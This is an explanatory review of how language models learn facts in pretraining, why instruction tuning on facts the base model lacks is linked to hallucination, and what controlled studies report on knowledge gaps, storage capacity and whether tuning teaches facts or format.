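# Facts learned in pretraining, facts in instruction-tuning data, and hallucination

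## Two stages of training and the gap between them

A large language model learns most of the facts it can state in pretraining, when its developers train it to predict text from a very large corpus. In instruction tuning, the developers then train it on a much smaller set of prompts with written answers so that it responds to questions the way an assistant would. Some of those answers contain facts that the model didn't learn in pretraining. Researchers have suspected since at least 2021 that training on such answers makes models hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fluently as truths. Controlled experiments on the question followed in 2024.

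In an invented example, a tuning dataset contains the question "Where was the organ builder Matthias Oberlehner born?" with the answer "Steyr". The pretraining corpus barely mentions Oberlehner, and before tuning the model answers "Vienna" on one attempt and "Salzburg" on the next. Tuning still trains it to answer "Steyr".

Such cases are common in real question sets. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, before any tuning. They asked it 7,921 questions of the form "Where was X born?", with 170 attempts at each. For 4,170 of the questions, slightly more than half, every attempt was wrong. Birthplaces are a hard category. When the questions asked which country a place is in, the model got every attempt wrong on only 364 of 7,890.

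### From base model to assistant

Pretraining works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training lowers the next-token loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token that comes next and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 6.9 if the model gave it a probability of 0.001. The model learns facts as a by-product of reducing this loss. For example, giving "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" lowers the loss on the many documents where that sentence occurs. A model's parametric knowledge is the set of facts it can produce from its weights alone, without documents or search.

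The base model is the model after pretraining and before any instruction tuning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step in making a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" phase followed, with 100 billion tokens selected for math, code and general knowledge, and then a phase on long documents with another 50 or 100 billion. The Olmo team deliberately included instruction data in the midtraining mix, so the boundary around the base model is less clean than the definition suggests. This matters little for measuring knowledge, because the relevant facts are those the model can produce when tuning starts.

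A base model continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned version of the same model, replied in two sentences with Bush's name and the dates of his terms. The base model already produced the name, so tuning changed the form of the output and where it stopped.

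Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, gets this result with the same loss as pretraining. The training text is now a prompt $P$ followed by a desired response $r$, and developers usually count only the tokens of the response:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(r_t \mid P, r_1, \ldots, r_{t-1})$$

The sum covers everything in the response, including the polite opening, the line breaks and the word "Steyr". The loss on that word is small if the base model already associates Oberlehner with Steyr and large if it doesn't, but the target is the same either way. The formula has no term for whether the model had any basis for the answer, and it rewards "I don't know" only if somebody wrote that into the response.

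Tuning uses much less text than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reused most of the Olmo 3 tuning recipe, lists 2.1 million examples for the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model took about 56 days to train, with about 47 for the base model and about 9 for everything afterwards, including repeated runs to find good settings.

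Two further stages usually follow. Preference tuning trains the model on pairs of complete responses to the same prompt, making the better response more likely. According to Lambert, it mostly shapes style and brings a smaller gain in capabilities. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt tasks whose results a program can check, such as math problems, and reinforces the successful attempts. It improves performance mainly in those checkable domains.

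Commercial assistants go through all of these stages, but much of the evidence on unknown facts comes from models that went through SFT alone. Gekhman and colleagues, for example, tested only SFT models and left preference tuning to later work. Their findings may well carry over to commercial assistants, but this is not guaranteed.

### Where the written answers come from

Human writers are the oldest source of instruction-tuning data. Volunteers wrote the conversations in Open Assistant 1, a public dataset. A volunteer may draw on professional experience, local knowledge of a town such as Steyr, or an encyclopedia. Any of these can supply a fact that appears only once in the pretraining corpus or not at all.

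Some datasets reuse answers from internet forums. LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples from 2023, took a large part of its responses from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and the how-to site wikiHow. People who answer forum questions tend to be specialists in the topic, so their answers are good but also likely to contain details that a general corpus covers thinly. A thread may also be newer than the corpus.

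Most instruction-tuning data now come from other language models. Alpaca, a widely used dataset from 2023, consists of outputs from a much larger OpenAI model, and the SFT data for Olmo 3 also include synthetic examples. A larger model trained on more text will generally have stored more rare facts than the small model that learns to imitate it. But the larger model also makes errors, and nothing in the dataset distinguishes them from its correct answers.

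The people and models that write instruction-tuning data normally do so without information about what the model being trained has stored. For example, a developer can use Open Assistant 1 to tune a model with one billion parameters or one with a hundred billion, and the data contains the word "Steyr" in both cases.

### The gap as a set

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, give the mismatch a precise form. They break each response $R$ in a dataset $D$ into atomic claims, single statements that one can check separately. Collecting the claims from all responses gives $K(D)$, the knowledge in the dataset. The facts that the base model has reliably stored form another set, $K(M_{\text{base}})$. The knowledge gap is what remains of the first set after removing everything in the other:

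$$\text{gap} = K(D) \setminus K(M_{\text{base}})$$

Suppose the whole dataset is one reply about Oberlehner and his trade, and the reply contains ten claims.

| Claim in the reply | Known to the base model? |
|---|---|
| Organ builders make and repair pipe organs | yes |
| A pipe organ sounds when air passes through its pipes | yes |
| Longer pipes give lower notes | yes |
| Stops switch sets of pipes on and off | yes |
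| Steyr is a city in Austria | yes |
| Vienna is the capital of Austria | yes |
| Anton Bruckner was an organist | yes |
| Oberlehner was born in Steyr | no |
| Oberlehner was born in 1841 | no |
| Oberlehner trained in Vienna | no |

The gap consists of the last three claims, 30% of the total. The millions of other facts that the base model knows don't count, because they aren't in the dataset. The size of the gap depends on both the dataset and the base model. A bigger base model might know the birthplace, which would shrink the gap to two claims for the same dataset.

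Whether a claim is in the gap does not depend on whether it is true. If the writer misremembered and Oberlehner was really born in 1814, the claim that Oberlehner was born in 1841 is false but still in the gap. A popular misconception that the writer shares and the base model learned in pretraining is also false, but it is outside the gap. Becker and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that external evidence can support a claim the base model has not learned, and that a base model can learn false claims.

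Their definition also excludes claims that the prompt already supplies. If a user pastes in a biography of Oberlehner and asks for a summary, his birthplace would not be part of the gap. Unstated knowledge counts if the response depends on it. For example, to write a haiku, a model needs to know that the form has three lines and a fixed pattern of syllables, though the haiku itself need not mention this.

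In real data, the gap covers a sizable minority of the claims. Becker and colleagues extracted 64,301 claims from 3,467 first exchanges in the English part of Open Assistant 1. Of these, 39,853 required stored knowledge, and the rest depended on context, opinion or general reasoning. Of the knowledge-dependent claims, 20.6% were missing from the stored knowledge of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and 19.3% were missing from that of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. These are estimates, since nobody can read $K(M_{\text{base}})$ directly from the weights, and they depend heavily on the test. Under the strictest threshold tried, the share for Qwen rises to about 46%.

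### Two kinds of error

"Hallucination" has no settled definition in research on language models. Gekhman and colleagues adopt a common division between failures of faithfulness, where an output contradicts a document in the prompt (as when a summary misreports its source), and failures of factuality, where it contradicts facts about the world. The knowledge gap concerns factuality. A hallucination here is a false factual claim that a model makes from its parametric knowledge, so declining to answer does not count.

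Two quite different failures fit that definition.

A tuned model makes an error on a known fact when it wrongly answers a question that the base model could answer. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, illustrate this with a base model that places Milan in Italy. After tuning teaches the model that "Bergadena", a made-up name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, it answers incorrectly about real cities such as Milan.

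An error on an unknown fact is an invented answer to a question that the base model could not answer. One question in the data of Gekhman and colleagues is "Where is Benedict located?", and the expected answer is Hubbard County. The base model, PaLM 2-S, answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas on different attempts. If a tuned version replies "Louisiana", it has guessed when it could have abstained, but it has not lost any knowledge. The base model was also guessing, after a prompt with four worked examples that each ended in an answer. Tuning therefore does not have to create the guessing, but it can make guessing the standard response to a question or train the model to say that it does not know.

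Accuracy can reveal only one of the two errors. On questions about known facts, accuracy starts high, so it drops if the model loses a fact such as the one about Milan. On questions about unknown facts, accuracy starts at roughly zero and stays there whether the model invents a county or admits ignorance, so a study that reports only accuracy will miss any increase in invented answers about Benedict. Counting false claims in long responses captures both errors but doesn't separate them.

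Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) argue in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* that the two kinds of error also call for different remedies. A model that lacks the knowledge should consult an outside source or abstain, while a better prompt or an intervention in the model's computation may bring out knowledge it already has. The researchers tested this by adding an instruction to be factual and precise. Depending on the model, dataset and prompt type, the instruction corrected between 9% and 51% of errors on facts the model had, and never more than 3.2% of errors on facts it lacked.

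The models' errors on known facts came from changes to the prompt, though, not from tuning. Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland under one prompt and the Arctic fox under another that asked for entirely factual answers. Across models and prompts, such errors affected 4% to 24% of the questions that the models had previously answered reliably. A wrong answer after tuning is therefore weak evidence that tuning caused damage, unless the study has a control. In the controlled experiments on tuning, the control is a comparison model trained only on known facts.

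Studies often measure only one of the two errors. Gekhman and colleagues define hallucination as failure on a question that the model could answer after pretraining. Kaplan and colleagues use the same definition and explicitly exclude hallucinations caused by gaps in pretraining. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the opposite case, questions that require concepts beyond the base model's knowledge. Becker and colleagues count false claims in long answers without sorting them by whether the base model had learned the fact.

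All four papers use the word "hallucination", and they cite findings from one another under that label. For example, Becker and colleagues cite both Gekhman's and Kaplan's teams for the point that tuning on unknown claims pushes models to assert things beyond their knowledge. But those two studies mainly measured how many questions a model used to get right and now gets wrong.

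## How a fact gets into the weights, and why tuning is a poor way to add one

The knowledge gap does harm largely because instruction tuning is a poor way to fill it. Training on "Steyr" can teach a model to answer when asked where Oberlehner was born, but tuning is much worse at adding a fact that the model can use in other contexts, and the attempt often damages facts the model already had. A well-known fact appears hundreds or thousands of times in the pretraining data, in different wordings, while a new fact may appear in only one answer in a tuning set.

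### Common facts and rare facts

How well a model learns a fact depends heavily on how often the fact occurs in the training text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured this for closed-book question answering, where a model answers only from what is stored in its weights. For questions like "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the pretraining documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This count is a rough measure of how often the fact appears. When the researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

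Even so, the number of relevant documents predicts accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions that had around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000.

Two checks count against the possibility that rare questions are simply harder. People who could read the supporting text did best on the questions with few relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a whole web corpus and once on the same corpus without any documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing those documents markedly lowered accuracy on questions about common facts but barely changed it on questions about rare facts, because the original model had already answered most of those wrongly.

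Larger models recall rare facts better, but the improvement is slow. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in model size. If that trend continued, a BLOOM model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match human accuracy (the paper's introduction gives $10^{15}$ as an example). This estimate extrapolates over many orders of magnitude, and training has changed since. The largest models of BLOOM's time trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, while Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion.

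More text probably helps less than one might hope, because facts that are rare in one corpus tend to be rare in others. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by their number of relevant documents in five different corpora, and the rankings correlated at 0.87 or higher. Most of these questions have between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, but a birthplace that a volunteer knows from living in the town may have only one or two.

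### Storing a fact and being able to use it

Frequency is not enough, because a model can memorize a text and still be unable to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with 100,000 invented people. Each person had a six-sentence biography that gave their birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They pretrained small models from scratch on all the biographies, then tuned them on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the same kinds of questions about the other half.

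The result depended on how varied the biographies were.

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers about people in the test half |
|---|---|
| One text, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

The models trained on one fixed text per person had memorized those texts. When they continued a biography, they predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. Neither a larger model nor more repetition helped. In some failed runs, the model had seen each biography 1,350 times.

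To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read a person's attributes from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. With one fixed text per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time from the state after the biography's opening, but almost always from the state at the word just before the employer's name. The model had learned something like "the person who was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton and studied communications at MIT works at Meta". That association doesn't help when a question contains only the name. With five varied biographies per person, the model had attached the facts to the name, and the classifiers could read nearly every attribute before the biography had stated any of them.

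Tuning could not repair the badly stored facts. To test whether tuning had erased them, the researchers froze the pretrained weights and trained only a small add-on, but accuracy improved slightly at best. Two changes to pretraining did help. When pretraining included questions about half of the people from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. Giving varied biographies to only some of the people also improved answers about the rest, so a model may learn from heavily documented people how to store facts about obscure ones.

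The experiment used small models and an artificial world in which facts appeared only in the biographies. Still, it suggests that if a tuning example links "Steyr" to one question about Oberlehner in one wording, the model may learn to answer that question but remain unable to use his birthplace when a user asks for a short biography. The experiment also makes it harder to say which facts a model knows, because a base model may have stored a fact in its weights but be unable to produce it in a given test.

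### How much a model can store

Lack of space is not a likely reason for the difficulty. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated capacity in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, again with invented biographies. They measured knowledge in bits. Choosing one city out of 200 equally likely ones takes $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6 bits. Their people had 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers. The employer determined the place of work, so the place of work added nothing. One person's attributes therefore come to

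$$\log_2 67{,}200 + \log_2 200 + \log_2 300 + \log_2 100 + \log_2 263 \approx 47 \text{ bits}$$

The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when they saw it 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can hold 200 million bits, enough for the attributes of about 4.3 million people, or about half as many people at 1 bit. Storing each name takes a few more bits, which lowers both figures somewhat. A model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits at the higher rate, which the researchers roughly estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

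An exposure here means one encounter with the fact, in any wording, so a single pass through a corpus can include many exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through Common Crawl, a very large archive of web pages, might present the capital of the United States a million times.

Worthless text in the training data also does more harm to the learning of facts with few exposures. In one experiment, the training data had seven tokens of worthless text for every useful one. Capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 with 100 exposures per fact, but by a factor of only 1.3 with 1,000. Starting each useful document with a special token, much like putting "wikipedia.org" at the top of every Wikipedia article, reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

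An instruction-tuning set contains very little knowledge by this measure. Becker and colleagues' estimate for Open Assistant 1 implies about 8,200 claims that Qwen3-4B-Base has not learned. If each claim took 20 bits, a generous allowance for a single attribute, together they would take 164,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, storing them would require 82,000 of the model's four billion parameters. Since the model has enough capacity, the difficulty must lie in how it learns the facts.

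### From statistics to facts about individuals

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked this learning over time and then tried to add new facts to the finished model. They adapted the same kind of invented biography. Their standard setup used 64,000 people with six attributes each and a model with 44 million parameters.

Each training example was a new biography of a randomly chosen person, with one sentence per attribute in random order. For each person, the researchers used 20 of each attribute's 25 sentence templates in training and kept the other five for testing, so the model could not do well by repeating sentences it had seen.

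They measured knowledge by the model's loss on only the attribute values, such as "Shanghai" or "Statistics". For comparison, they calculated the loss of an ideal model that uses how common each value is but has no information about individuals. If there are 100 equally common majors, this model gives each a probability of 1% and has a loss of $\log 100$, about 4.6. A trained model can do better than this "no knowledge" baseline only if it has learned something about particular people.

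Training went through three phases. In the first, which was very short, the model learned which values occur and how often, and its loss fell to the baseline. In the second, the loss stayed there for a long time, and this plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. The model started to connect names with attributes only in the last phase.

Zucchet and colleagues attribute the plateau to attention, the part of the network that moves information from one position in the text to another. To predict "Shanghai", the model has to move information about the name to the position where the city appears. Until the attention layers do this reliably, an error on the city produces only a weak and noisy correction to what the model stores about the name. They tested this explanation by training a new model with the attention patterns of a fully trained one, and the plateau disappeared.

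The model also left the plateau sooner when some people occurred more often than others in the data, though it then took longer to learn the people who appeared rarely. Training on a small group first and then on the full population combined the advantages of uneven and even distributions. With 128,000 people and 16,000 training steps, this schedule reached 94.9% accuracy on the attributes. A model that spent all its steps on 83,000 of the people would have scored 63.3% over the full population, because it would have learned nothing about the rest.

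### Overconfidence about strangers

The researchers also tested the model on 16,000 people who never appeared in training. The weights held no information about where these people were born, so the model could at best match the baseline. It did so during the plateau, but soon after it began to learn facts about individuals, its loss on the unseen people rose above the baseline.

A loss that high means the model is confidently wrong. Suppose it has to predict which of the 100 majors goes with an unknown name. If it puts 90% of the probability on a single guess and divides the rest evenly, its average loss is about 6.8, compared with 4.6 for a model that spreads the probability evenly across all 100. In the experiment, the overconfidence appeared at the same time as the knowledge.

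The model was already guessing at unknown facts before any tuning, like the base model that guessed at the location of Benedict. No human writer had yet shown it how to answer questions beyond what it had learned. Zucchet and colleagues did find that it was less confident about people absent from its training data than about people in it, so its probabilities still gave some indication of which facts it had learned.

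### What happens when new people arrive

The same researchers then fine-tuned the finished model on biographies of new people. Within the first few hundred steps, its performance on the original population collapsed, while it learned very little about the new people. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. With much longer training, the model learned the new people. Even when the average loss had risen close to the baseline, the model still predicted some of the old attributes correctly.

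One remedy is replay, which means mixing some of the old biographies into the new training data. In this experiment, it reduced the damage at the end of fine-tuning and helped the model recover, but it did not prevent the initial drop.

The new names seem to cause the damage. When Zucchet and colleagues instead fine-tuned a model on people it had seen only rarely in pretraining, there was no such rapid drop, and accuracy on those 120,000 people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. Further training on a half-learned fact thus appears much safer than training on a completely new one. The attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning on new people, so the researchers concluded that new associations interfere with old ones in the layers where the network stores them.

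The effect is probably weaker in ordinary instruction tuning than in this experiment. The small model had been trained only on biographies, and fine-tuning without replay used only biographies of new people. In an instruction-tuning set, unknown facts are usually a minority among familiar facts and general text. Zucchet and colleagues note that forgetting was more severe than in related work on a real language model, and suggest that the abrupt change in data is the likely reason.

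### Hundreds of exposures against a handful

In Zucchet and colleagues' standard training run, the model saw about two million biographies, roughly 32 per person, nearly all worded differently. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed 1,000 exposures per fact to store 2 bits per parameter. A fact in an instruction-tuning set usually occurs in one answer, so the model sees it once per pass over the data. With three passes, the model sees Oberlehner's birthplace three times, always in the same sentence.

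The raw counts overstate the difference somewhat. A pretrained model already has the attention patterns it needs for recall, and when Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on successive groups of people, later groups became easier to learn. A short question with a one-word answer also concentrates the training on the fact, whereas a biography or web page contains much else. But in controlled experiments, real models still fit unknown examples slowly, and extra passes repeat the same examples without adding variety.

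### Fine-tuning to add facts on purpose

Developers sometimes fine-tune a model to give it new facts, such as facts about events after its pretraining data ends. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared this with retrieval-augmented generation. A retrieval system searches a collection of documents for passages similar to the user's question and puts the best matches into the prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

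The researchers collected Wikipedia articles on events in the United States between August and November 2023, which the three tested models could not have seen. They used GPT-4 to help write 910 multiple-choice questions about these events. Their fine-tuning continued pretraining on the article text for at most five passes, so it was not instruction tuning. In a second version, they added ten paraphrases of each passage.

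| Model | No new information | Fine-tuned on articles | Fine-tuned with paraphrases | Retrieval, no fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% |

The models could answer some questions without any new information because older knowledge helped them guess. Plain fine-tuning added little for two of them and made Llama 2 worse than random choice among four options. Training on paraphrases helped all three, and accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases, as expected from Allen-Zhu and Li's results. Retrieval still did far better. Retrieval with a fine-tuned model did worse than retrieval with the original model.

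The comparison favors retrieval in one respect, because GPT-4 wrote each question from a passage in the collection the system searched. Retrieval's advantage was smaller on existing exam questions in five school and college subjects. In anatomy, for example, Mistral's accuracy rose from 55.6% to 57.0% with fine-tuning and to 68.1% with retrieval. But models do not reliably follow retrieved passages in the prompt. *FineTuneBench* (2024), a study of commercial fine-tuning services, notes that this is a particular problem when a passage conflicts with what the model learned in pretraining.

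### Three thousand facts in a small adapter

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, trained on question-answer pairs, which is closer to instruction tuning. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the weights of a model and trains a small addition to them. If $W_0$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted matrix is

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

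where $B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ a short, wide one. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, determines how many new numbers there are to train. Pletenev and colleagues used rank 1, the smallest possible, in three matrices per layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That comes to about 1.8 million trainable weights in a model with eight billion.

The researchers generated 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia, and asked the model each one ten times, with a different set of worked examples in the prompt each time. For 14,373 questions, it never gave the correct answer. They trained adapters on 1 to 3,000 of these unknown facts, with ten passes over the data, then asked all the questions again and ran MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

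| Unknown facts in training | Share learned | MMLU score | MMLU score with ten paraphrases per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.7% | – |
| 1 | 100% | 68.2% | 67.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 61.5% | 62.4% |
| 50 | 100% | 66.0% | 66.8% |
| 100 | 98% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| 500 | 100% | 64.9% | 56.6% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 57.9% | 44.1% |

The adapter learned nearly all of the facts in ten passes, but the test questions were the same as the training questions. This doesn't settle whether tuning is a good way to add facts, because it shows that the model could repeat answers it had practiced but leaves open whether it could use the facts elsewhere. Paraphrases should help with that, but in the largest run, which included them, the adapter learned 99% of the 3,000 facts and the MMLU score fell by more than 23 points.

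The adapter again seemed to have enough space. At 17 bits per answer, enough to pick one of about 130,000 possibilities, 3,000 facts need roughly 51,000 bits, or about 0.03 bits per trainable weight. An adapter may hold less per weight than a full model because it can act only through the frozen network. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) aims to measure this capacity and notes that nobody had yet compared it with a full model's. Even if an adapter could store only a tenth of Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per weight, it would have room for the 3,000 facts several times over.

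Both kinds of error appear in these runs. Before training, the model had answered 2,732 of the questions correctly with every set of worked examples. After training on ten unknown facts, it got 409 of these wrong every time. Some of these errors were less serious than others. In one case, the model had placed a person's birth in Iran and afterwards answered "Tehran", which the scoring counted as a lost fact. Other answers were plainly wrong. The adapters trained on ten facts produced "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times, while the original model's most common answer came up 661 times.

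After training on ten unknown facts, the model also stopped declining to answer. The original model had declined 3,189 times, in about 15% of cases, with phrases such as "I couldn't find any information". After training on a single unknown fact, the model still declined 758 times, but when Pletenev and colleagues added ten facts that it already knew well, it never declined. The added facts were not new to the model, but every training example, known or unknown, contained an answer. This suggests that the habit of always answering can come from the form of the examples, though the cleanest test would have been to train an adapter on known facts alone, which they did not do.

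## Does instruction tuning teach facts or format?

A common view is that instruction tuning teaches a model how to present its answers, while the content comes from pretraining. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this the dominant perspective. The evidence for this view is fairly good for facts but weaker for skills such as solving math problems.

### Wrong answers in the prompt

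Some of the early evidence comes from experiments without any tuning. In-context learning means putting a few worked examples into the prompt so that the model continues the pattern, with no change to its weights. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the answers in those examples need to be correct. A prompt for sentiment analysis might contain 16 reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", then a new review for the model to label. The researchers replaced each label with one picked at random from the possible labels, so in a two-label task about half of the labels were wrong.

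They tested six language models, including GPT-3, with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters. They ran each with two methods of computing an answer, which is why the paper lists 12 models. The 26 datasets covered multiple-choice questions and classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech or paraphrases, but the two largest models ran on only six of them. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all models, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

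Randomly labeled examples still kept most of the advantage over a prompt with no examples. To find out why, Min and colleagues changed other parts of the examples. Replacing the reviews with random sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with the standard method of computing answers, but made little difference with the other method. When the examples no longer paired inputs with labels, the models did about as badly as with no examples, or worse. The models apparently picked up the kind of text, the possible answers and the layout from the examples, and relied on pretraining for the link between a review and its label.

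Some results differed from the averages. On a dataset of financial phrases, random labels lowered one model's score, GPT-J's, by nearly 14 points. Min and colleagues also cite later work in which systematically reversed labels lowered performance substantially.

This supports the common view of tuning only indirectly, because the experiment did not change any weights. Every task in it also offered a fixed set of answers, so none required a model to produce a birthplace from memory. The researchers suggest that instructions likewise help a model recover abilities it already has, but they left most of the testing to others. There is also reason to expect tuning to differ from prompting, since a model can ignore a wrong label in its prompt, whereas in tuning the loss pushes the weights toward that label on every pass. Pletenev and colleagues' adapters reproduced nearly all of their training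 answers after ten passes.

### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 prompt-response pairs, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference tuning or reinforcement learning. The set included material from Stack Exchange and wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit, 50 examples from a collection of language tasks, and 200 responses that the researchers wrote in a uniform assistant style.

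"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tests what it calls the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all of its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that tuning only teaches it which formats to use when it responds to people. Pretraining text contains many formats, such as news reports, forum arguments and exam papers. Under this hypothesis, tuning selects the one in which a helpful assistant replies.

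For each of 300 test prompts, crowd workers compared LIMA's response with another model's and chose the better one or called it a tie. The other models were the versions available in April 2023.

| Compared with | LIMA's response preferred or tied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard | 58% |
| DaVinci003 (an OpenAI model trained on human feedback) | 65% |

The workers also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size tuned on the 52,000 Alpaca examples. In smaller experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, ChatGPT graded responses on a six-point scale. Using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not raise the grade, but filtering them for quality and style raised it by half a point. Adding 30 conversations to the original 1,000 examples increased the share of excellent replies in multi-turn dialogue from 45.2% to 76.1%.

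These results are weak evidence about factual knowledge, because the workers only chose which answer they preferred. Someone can prefer a clear, well-organized answer without noticing that it gets a date wrong, and answers to many prompts for advice or fiction contain few facts to check. In one conversation in the paper, LIMA makes an easily missed error about a fact it evidently had. It mentions Neil Armstrong's first step on the Moon, but a few turns later it writes a time-travel essay in which Buzz Aldrin steps out first and Armstrong follows.

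The hypothesis also combines three claims that people often treat as one:

- tuning adds few facts;
- tuning adds few skills;
- tuning needs little data.

Any of these can be true without the others. For instance, a few hundred examples could teach a model a few hundred facts, and a developer might need a million examples to bring out a skill the model already had. LIMA's human comparison is mainly evidence about how much data is needed, and only for producing chat responses that people like.

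### Which tokens tuning changes

A more direct test compares a tuned model with its base model one token at a time. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the tuned model write a response, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the response so far, and looked up how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice.

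The token that Llama 2 7B's chat version chose was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Lin and colleagues call the remaining positions "shifted". Across three pairs of models, they report a shifted share of 5% to 7%, slightly below the 7.8% that these averages imply.

Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to apologies and refusals. Words that carried facts were mostly unshifted, including, in one response, the answer "Chihuahua" and the details of the dog's weight and length. The two models' predictions also became more similar as a response went on.

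If tuning mainly changes style, a prompt should have much of the same effect. URIAL, a method from Lin and colleagues, uses a fixed prompt with general instructions and three examples in the style of an assistant. With this prompt, some base models, including Mistral 7B, matched or outscored their tuned versions on a set of 1,000 instructions.

This is good evidence that tuning leaves most factual content unchanged. But the base model always continued from the tuned model's words, so the test shows what it would write after an opening that tuning had supplied. The small share of tokens that shift can also matter a lot, since 7% of a 200-token response is 14 tokens, and one of them could be a birthplace or the start of "I don't know". And if both models rank "Vienna" first after "Oberlehner was born in", the position counts as unshifted whether or not that is correct.

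Reinforcement learning seems to produce a similar pattern. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-Math-7B during this training and found that most token choices stayed stable, while the changes became concentrated in a small subset of them.

### Style without facts

The answers used for instruction tuning can also come from a model with more factual knowledge than the one being tuned. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tuned GPT-2 and two LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from conversations that users had posted online. When crowd workers compared responses to 255 prompts, they rated about 70% of the tuned models' responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

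Accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about topics in Wikipedia, gave a very different picture.

| Tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT responses | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 short factual questions answered by ChatGPT | 22% | 27% |

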